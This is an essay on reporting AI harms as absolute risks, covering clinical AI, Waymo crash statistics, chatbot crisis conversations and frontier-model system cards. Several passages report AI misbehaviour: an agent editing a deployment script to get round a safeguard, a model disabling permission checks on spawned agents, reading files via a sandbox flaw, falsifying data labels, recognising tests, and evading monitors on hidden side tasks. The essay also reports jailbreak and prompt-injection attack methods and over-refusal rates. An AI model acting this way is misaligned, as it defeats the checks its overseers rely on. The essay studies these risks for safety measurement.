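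The trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records, as the earlier study had. If both studies' best estimates are right, the tool would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year at Penda but only about 2,000 treatment failures, or one failure prevented for every 14 errors prevented. This ratio is very uncertain. In the first study, Penda coached clinicians to act on the alerts and showed them how they ranked against their peers, but the trial added no such incentives. Before the coaching began, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, and the interval included zero.

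There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take a much larger trial, with more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the results may not apply to a tool built on a current one.

Another Kenyan study, reported in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), found harmful AI recommendations in 7.8% of encounters across 16 clinics. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 59% of those cases. Per 1,000 encounters, that is 78 with harmful recommendations and about 46 in which clinicians adopted them at least in part. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

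### Crashes per million miles

The natural way to measure harm from driverless taxis is per mile, in comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the taxi.

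| Worst result of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes against number expected | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

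The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact. Ignoring chance error in the human rates is reasonable because they come from billions of miles, but the intervals also leave out any bias in how people record crashes.

The equivalent of an NNT is the distance driven for each crash avoided, which is about 320,000 miles for crashes with any injury and 4.9 million miles for those with a serious injury or death. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026, which works out to roughly one fewer crash with a serious injury or death every eight or nine days.

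Waymo advises against comparing drivers by miles per crash, for much the same reason that NNTs are hard to compare. Increasing miles per crash from 750,000 to 1 million reduces the crash rate by 25%, while increasing it from 250,000 to 500,000 reduces the rate by 50%, although both add 250,000 miles.

Results for a single city can be much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta, they would have had about 1.9, and a taxi as dangerous as a human driver would have a 15% chance of having none. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes an earlier update in which Atlanta had zero crashes against an expected 1.2, which such a taxi would have had about a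 30% chance of matching.

The benefit also varies by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, found that injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than with human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). In the newer data, rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common.

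### Is the human benchmark fair?

Critics can question which roads, crashes and drivers the comparison includes. Waymo limits it to surface streets, because its taxis have driven few miles on freeways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore can't be applied to a taxi service that mostly uses freeways.

Surface streets also differ in risk. The human benchmark is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo's analysts use local data and give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. They can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's taxis do less late-night driving than the average car, part of their advantage may come from when they drive.

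Unreported crashes are a bigger problem. Waymo has to report even minor contact that damages property, but human drivers often don't call the police. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate, and would still be 74% lower without the adjustment. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes there would make its advantage look too small.

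The main results use injuries and airbag deployments because including minor crashes would make the comparison much less fair. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few people would report a bump like that to the police, so counting every collision would compare nearly all of Waymo's minor crashes with only some of those involving human drivers.

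Using the wrong unit can also cause a large error. Police records show an average of about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so the number of crashed vehicles per mile is nearly twice the number of crashes per mile. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles in crashes, so the human rate used for comparison has to count vehicles too. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

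The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That benchmark is right for measuring how Waymo changes the current number of crashes, but a careful driver choosing between driving a new car and taking a Waymo needs a different one. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% less common than for all human-driven cars and 90% less common than for recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. The study doesn't separate out sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

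Even a perfect benchmark applies only to trips that people would otherwise have made by car. A taxi ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds to the risk on the road. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so it reduces the total as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. If only 10% did, every million miles would avoid 0.38 injury crashes and add 0.67. Waymo is therefore mistaken when it argues that its taxis would increase the number of crashes only if they raised total driving by more than 80%. The true share of miles that replace human driving is probably well above 18%, since many passengers would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi with a human driver, but crash data alone can't establish the share.

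### Why deaths take longer to measure

Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test. Suppose human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles and driverless taxis have 80% fewer. The taxis would need to drive about 720 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so detecting an 80% reduction in those with the same probability would take about 2 million miles.

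Each test needs as many miles as human drivers would take to have about 7 crashes of the kind being tested, which is hundreds of times more miles for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. A smaller improvement takes more miles to detect. If the taxi were only 20% safer, the operator would need about 18 billion miles for deaths and 50 million for injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them.

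### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

Chatbot developers have far more data than Penda or Waymo, but they usually see only the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each of three kinds of difficulty. The last column multiplies those shares by the 1.2 billion weekly users the company reported in September 2026, assuming the shares haven't changed.

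| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding the counts would count some people more than once. The shares of users and messages can't be converted into each other, partly because a user counts after a single relevant conversation, however many other messages they send. The definitions for suicide also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

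The figure of 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent is based on what users wrote, not on whether ChatGPT harmed them. Many of them would have been suicidal without ever using a chatbot. If OpenAI doubled its number of users, the count would double even if nobody's mental health changed. If ChatGPT became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might use it, and the count could rise even as harm fell.

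People in distress seem to seek out these products. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other mental health help. The share was almost half among users with severe psychological distress. A product that attracts such users will have a higher rate of crisis conversations than one that people use mainly for programming, even if both respond equally well.

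To estimate harm, we would need to know at least the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI gives only a relative change, estimating that the update reduced responses that fall short of its standards for conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That could be a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.8 million people received one response a week, the update would prevent 117,000 bad responses a week in the first case and 11,700 in the second.

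OpenAI also reports that its updated model met the company's standards in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The remaining 9% can't be used as the failure rate in actual use, because OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, as it did when testing GPT-6 Astra.

The prevalence estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI publishes no intervals for them. The company accepts some false flags from its detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users as suicidal, those users would make up a third of the 0.15%, or 600,000 of the 1.8 million people. The detector could also miss people who never state their intentions openly.

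### When a chatbot distorts someone's beliefs

Anthropic's researchers tried to measure the chatbot's effect on the user more directly in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which includes being led to false beliefs, giving up one's own moral judgment and acting against one's values.

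The study distinguishes the potential for disempowerment from signs that it happened. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming their delusion that the government was pursuing them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The sample was so large that the 95% interval is only about 0.072% to 0.080%.

Signs that a conversation had actually distorted the user's view of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), a group that may overlap with the first, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it. The researchers looked for actual effects in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led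 to false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality and about 48,000 with signs of actual distortion. Both estimates depend on people using that chatbot the way they use Claude, which seems unlikely. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mostly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate without behaving any worse on a given subject.

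The researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, since many people never return to tell Claude what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could make the figures too high. The classifier was within one severity level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that still allows it to confuse mild cases with moderate ones, for example. With rates below 1 in 1,000, even a few such errors could affect the figures more than the sampling error in the published intervals.

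The study also has no comparison group. A user who asks Claude whether a partner is a narcissist might otherwise ask a friend or an online forum and get an equally confident answer. Estimating how many false beliefs Claude adds would require comparing its users with people who asked elsewhere. User ratings can't replace that comparison, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

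### How social media companies count

Social media companies have published similar percentages for years, usually as a share of views. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020. YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the following quarter were of videos that broke its rules.

These rates of 0.10% to 0.18% are shares of views, so they count something different from OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates, even though the numbers look close. A hateful post counts once each time someone views it, so widely seen posts weigh the most and posts removed before anyone views them add nothing. The figure therefore measures how much harmful material reaches people despite the company's moderation.

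OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who arrive with a problem, so its closest social media equivalent is the share of users who post about suicide. Anthropic's 0.076% is more like the share of views, because it depends on what Claude told the user. For ChatGPT, the equivalent would be the share of all responses in real traffic that fall short of OpenAI's standards. OpenAI must have an estimate of that share for conversations about suicide, since it reported that the share fell by 65%. Publishing the rates before and after that reduction would let others calculate how many bad responses remain.

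## Should risk reports on frontier AI state absolute risks?

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) publish a system card with each major release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers from all its models together. Both contain many measured rates, but Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophic harm with a word such as "low", and developers rarely say how many everyday failures to expect. They could state absolute risks now for harms they can count. Doing so for catastrophes is harder, because nobody can observe their rate.

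### What developers publish now

The table shows what two system cards from September 2026 reported alongside five of their results. Three are from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and two are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since issued a card for a newer model, which it introduced in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Result | Unit | Sample size | Interval | Comparator | Prevalence in real use | Expected count |
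|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: answers to harmful requests | Response | Not given | Yes | Earlier Claude models | No | No |
| Astra: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Task | 54,218 | Not in the text | GPT-5.6 Sol | Partly, since the tasks came from OpenAI's staff | No |
| Astra: unwanted actions in workplace software | Test task | Not given | No | GPT-5.6 models | No | No |
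| Astra: falsifying data labels | Run | 10,000 | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No |
| Mythos 5.1: catastrophe from misalignment | None | None | None | Earlier ratings | No | "Low" |

Readers can sometimes work out a missing sample size from the margin of error. Fable 5.1's harm rate without product instructions is 5.33%, plus or minus 0.73 points. If that margin is a 95% interval and the responses are independent, the sample was about 3,600 responses. Under the same assumptions, Claude Opus 5's rate of 3.66%, plus or minus 0.16 points, implies about 53,000. Anthropic may have tested Fable 5.1, the newer model, on fewer requests or calculated its margin differently, but the published table doesn't show which.

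Some developers publish less. For example, Google DeepMind's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported its automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not give the rate for either model.

The simulated coding work comes closest to an absolute risk. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had each model redo the last step in a simulated environment. An AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

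OpenAI reports 53% fewer flags with Astra than with Sol. In absolute terms, that is 7 fewer per 10,000 tasks, or one fewer for about every 1,400 tasks. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the latter figure is about 900 to 2,900 tasks. Over a million similar tasks, we would expect about 630 flags with Astra (430 to 880) and 1,350 with Sol.

OpenAI didn't take this last step, and it warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'. That difference is a good reason to attach a condition to the count, but the count would still be more useful for forecasting than most of the card's other results, which come from deliberately difficult tests.

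### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic uses verbal levels for its worst risks. In April 2026, it rated the overall misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it corrected the alignment risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". In August, it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

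Anthropic later explained that it had raised the rating because it was less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The word "low" therefore combines an estimate with the uncertainty around it. A developer could use numbers to report the two separately, for instance by saying that its best estimate was still 1 in 10,000 a year but the top of its range had risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

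Verbal risk levels such as "low" are also so broad that most new evidence doesn't change them. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic left the risk at "low", partly because it now uses a stronger monitor. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the rating whether the risk stayed the same or doubled.

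Outside reviewers have trouble with these levels too. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was "very low". Because Anthropic gave no number, readers can't tell how high the risk would have to be for that conclusion to be wrong.

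According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's explanation of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report, the report begins by defining an expected amount of catastrophic harm from misaligned models and splitting it into parts. Each part is the product of three terms, which are roughly how likely a type of misalignment is, how likely it is to lead to catastrophic harm, and how likely that harm is to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

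Anthropic then rates most of the terms in words. For misalignment it has already seen, the ratings are "high", "low" and "low". For unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, the first term is "very low", the second has no rating, and the third is "somewhat low".

Words like these can't be multiplied. If "high" means nearly certain and "low" means 10%, the first product is about 1%. If "low" means 1%, the product is about 0.01%. Two readers could therefore agree with every rating and still get results that differ by a factor of a hundred.

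An argument can have an unlikely conclusion even if each of its steps is likely. The explanation summarises one of Anthropic's arguments as saying that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many would probably happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or 41%. Each would need a chance of just over 84% for the conclusion to be more likely than not. Anthropic may well believe that its steps are much more certain than that, but readers can't check.

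### What does the EU ask for?

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, meaning one that could affect the public on a large scale. They can give a probability distribution, but they can also use words instead of numbers, either in a score such as "moderate" or in a matrix that combines verbal ratings of probability and impact.

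Signatories also have to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept. They normally define that level using measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they have to leave a safety margin.

Anthropic's framework for complying with the code has two such tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new attack methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. These tiers describe what a model can do, so a developer can meet the code's requirements without estimating how many additional attacks its model will cause.

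### What would numbers add?

Safeguards usually have drawbacks as well as benefits, and comparing the two requires absolute risks. The website instructions that cut Fable 5.1's harm rate from 5.33% to 0.47% also raise its refusal rate on harmless but sensitive requests from 0% to 0.34%. Suppose a million real requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. If the test rates held, the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause 68 needless refusals. With only 5,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, they would cause 17 needless refusals. Anthropic could replace these invented shares with real ones.

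Absolute figures also avoid a problem with relative ones, which can make the same result look small or large depending on whether they describe harmless or harmful answers. Anthropic says that its new model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Without product instructions, 94.67% of the new model's answers were harmless, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. In relative terms, the harmless share was 2.5% lower and the harm rate was 83% higher. The absolute difference is 24 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, an NNH of about 41.

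A limit on acceptable harm needs a number as well. Engineers set such limits for industrial safety equipment. At Safety Integrity Level 3, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. AI developers already use numerical thresholds for capability. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of AI progress, and thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on an internal engineering test. It hasn't published a comparable figure for the yearly chance of catastrophe it would accept.

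Finally, people can check a numerical forecast after release. OpenAI now runs a misalignment monitor whenever Astra uses software tools for outside customers. At launch, it could publish the rate of level-3 flags it expects, and a few months later, the rate it observed. If it forecast 430 to 880 flags per million tasks and found 3,000, either customers' tasks would be riskier than its staff's or the simulation would have missed something. A rating of "very low" could fit both the forecast and the result, so it wouldn't reveal the discrepancy.

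### Can anyone put a rate on a catastrophe?

The main objection is that there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Even ten years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 26%. Models also change every few months, so that record would be weak evidence about the latest release. Any figure such as "1 in 10,000 a year" is therefore a judgment rather than a measurement like the crash rates of driverless taxis.

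A rating of "low" is also a judgment about probability, and stating it as a number would at least make the judgment clear. Developers can also forecast the warning signs that would come before a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If it had published how many such incidents it expected, everyone could have seen how wrong the forecast was.

Another problem is that an estimate built from five or six guesses can look much more exact than it is, especially when quoted without its range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution, adapted from a method that engineers use for nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors start from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign each path a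 likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice.

A band such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year" is imprecise, but it still lets people compare risks and notice when an estimate changes. A bad guess is still a bad guess when it is given as a band. If two assessors choose bands a thousandfold apart, the developer should publish both, since the disagreement is probably the most useful thing to know.

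Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that safety depends on how software, people and institutions interact. Probabilistic risk assessment traditionally looks for chains of failures and multiplies their probabilities. This can miss accidents that happen when every part does what its designers intended.

One of OpenAI's own examples fits this argument. In the simulation, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. The danger came from combining an urgent request, an agent with permission to edit the script, and a safeguard that depended on that script. No component broke, so a failure rate for any one of them would not have revealed the danger.

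I don't think this rules out stating absolute risks, because OpenAI could still count the resulting event once it knew what to look for. But somebody has to study how the whole system works before choosing what to count.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want developers to map the paths from a hazard to a harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. They argue that capability tests and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, aren't enough unless someone has mapped those paths. They also point out that engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation look for firm guarantees against events that society won't accept, and use probabilities for the remaining risks. Current AI models are trained rather than built from a written specification,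 so developers can't yet offer many such guarantees.

### Attackers, tests and targets

A published misuse rate can go out of date as soon as attackers change their methods. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to make it help with cyberattacks. The company never got a complete working exploit from the model alone. By the rule of three, that would suggest a success rate of at most about 1 in 2,200 per request.

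That figure would be misleading because the testers adapted their requests as they went, so the results weren't independent. A rate per request also doesn't capture the four sessions in which they obtained an exploit by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Nor does it account for what weaker models could have done unaided. Anthropic expects they could have done about as well, in which case Fable 5.1 added little risk.

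For deliberate attacks, a developer can instead state the chance of success for a given amount of effort. Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These figures still apply only to Gray Swan's attacks, so they need a date and regular updates.

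Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at one reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. So it would be unwise to multiply 0.17% by the number of real tasks, however narrow the rate's confidence interval. Counts from actual use avoid much of this problem, provided the monitor catches the behaviour.

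Another worry is that a large denominator will make serious problems look negligible. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That means fewer than 100 cases per million completions, but it could still mean almost 100,000 per billion. Publishing the number of cases and the number of completions along with the rate would address this.

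Publishing a target may also encourage developers to improve the number without reducing the harm. Yu and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming with fixed safety metrics. A company with a limit on level-3 flags could make its monitor less sensitive or reclassify some incidents as level 2. A company can also game verbal ratings by stretching the meaning of "low".

Tests are harder to game when the developer hasn't trained on them. An attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used for training wrote half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, and OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished. An outside auditor who chose the cases and checked a sample of the monitor's decisions would provide more protection.

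### Why one total isn't enough

An average can hide how bad the worst cases are. Suppose two chatbots each give 100 answers, and each answer gets a harm score. The first chatbot scores 1 every time, while the second scores 0 on 95 answers and 20 on the other five. Both average 1, but the average of the worst 5% is 1 for the first and 20 for the second. Financial analysts call this worst-case average the conditional value at risk.

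*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied this measure to eleven models. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three AI judges scored every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. It combined the scores on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most harmful answers, and averaged the worst 5% for each model.

They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases or in how much their scores vary. The worst-case scores they list don't show such a large gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same average (0.46 and 0.45), and their worst-case scores were only 8% apart (3.50 and 3.78). All eleven models rank in the same order by worst case as by average, except that these two swap places.

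The same results also support the concern about worst cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in the study, the worst 5% of answers made up about 53% of its total score. For Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest, the worst 5% made up about 19%. If this pattern holds more widely, a safer model's remaining risk comes mostly from a few bad answers, which a small test could easily miss. Abhishek and colleagues don't present their scores as estimates of real-world harm rates, so nobody should convert them into numbers of people harmed.

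With catastrophes, the problem becomes extreme. Suppose an AI system causes 10,000 minor injuries a year and also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 100,000,000 = 100 a year

If one death counts as much as 1,000 minor injuries, the catastrophe contributes 100,000 to the yearly total and the actual injuries contribute 10,000, so an event that will almost certainly not happen makes up 91% of the expected harm. If the developer prevented half the injuries, the total would fall by less than 5%.

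Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million. The catastrophe then contributes only 1,000 to the total, and the injuries make up 91% of it. No safety test could distinguish between these two probabilities, and under either one, the next ten years would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe. A single total would therefore depend mainly on a probability that nobody can measure.

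The figure of "100 deaths a year" is also easy to misread. A road that kills 100 people a year does so every year, and engineers can study the crashes and fix it. The imagined system would kill nobody in most years, and after the one disaster it would be too late to learn from the data. A developer should report the two harms separately, so that progress on common injuries stays visible and a small chance of disaster isn't hidden in an average.

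### Which harms can developers count now?

An expected count is defensible when a harm is frequent and observable and has a reasonable comparator. Other harms need a different kind of statement.

| Harm | What a developer could state now | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes data or bypasses a control | Expected number per million tasks, compared with the previous model | The monitor makes mistakes |
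| Clinicians who use an AI tool make treatment errors | Expected number per 1,000 visits, with and without the tool | Results apply to similar clinics and tools |
| A chatbot responds badly to someone in crisis | Expected number of bad responses, not of people harmed | The developer rarely learns what happened next |
| An attacker hijacks an agent | Chance of success for a stated amount of effort | Attackers find new methods |
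| An agent misbehaves as part of a wider harmful plan | An upper limit | No confirmed cases to count |
| AI helps someone carry out a biological attack | Scenarios, results of uplift trials and a wide range | Attempts are rare and secret |
| Misaligned AI causes a global catastrophe | Scenarios, the argument for each step and a range of judgments | No track record |

Neither model in OpenAI's coding simulation received a flag at level 4, which covers misbehaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, or 55 per million. Even one real case could be serious, so this upper limit does little to show that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI would have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work.

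For the last two harms in the table, a clear scenario is more informative than a point estimate. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, suggest a format for describing risks in words. Each card identifies a risk, who it could harm and how, and what would have to happen for that harm to occur. They proposed the cards partly because automated benchmarks are poorly suited to changes in language and culture.

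Listing the necessary conditions also shows which parts of a scenario a developer can measure. To escape its developer's control, a model would first have to get out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Developers can measure how often such incidents occur per 1,000 test runs and compare one model with the next, even though they can't count the catastrophes that might follow.
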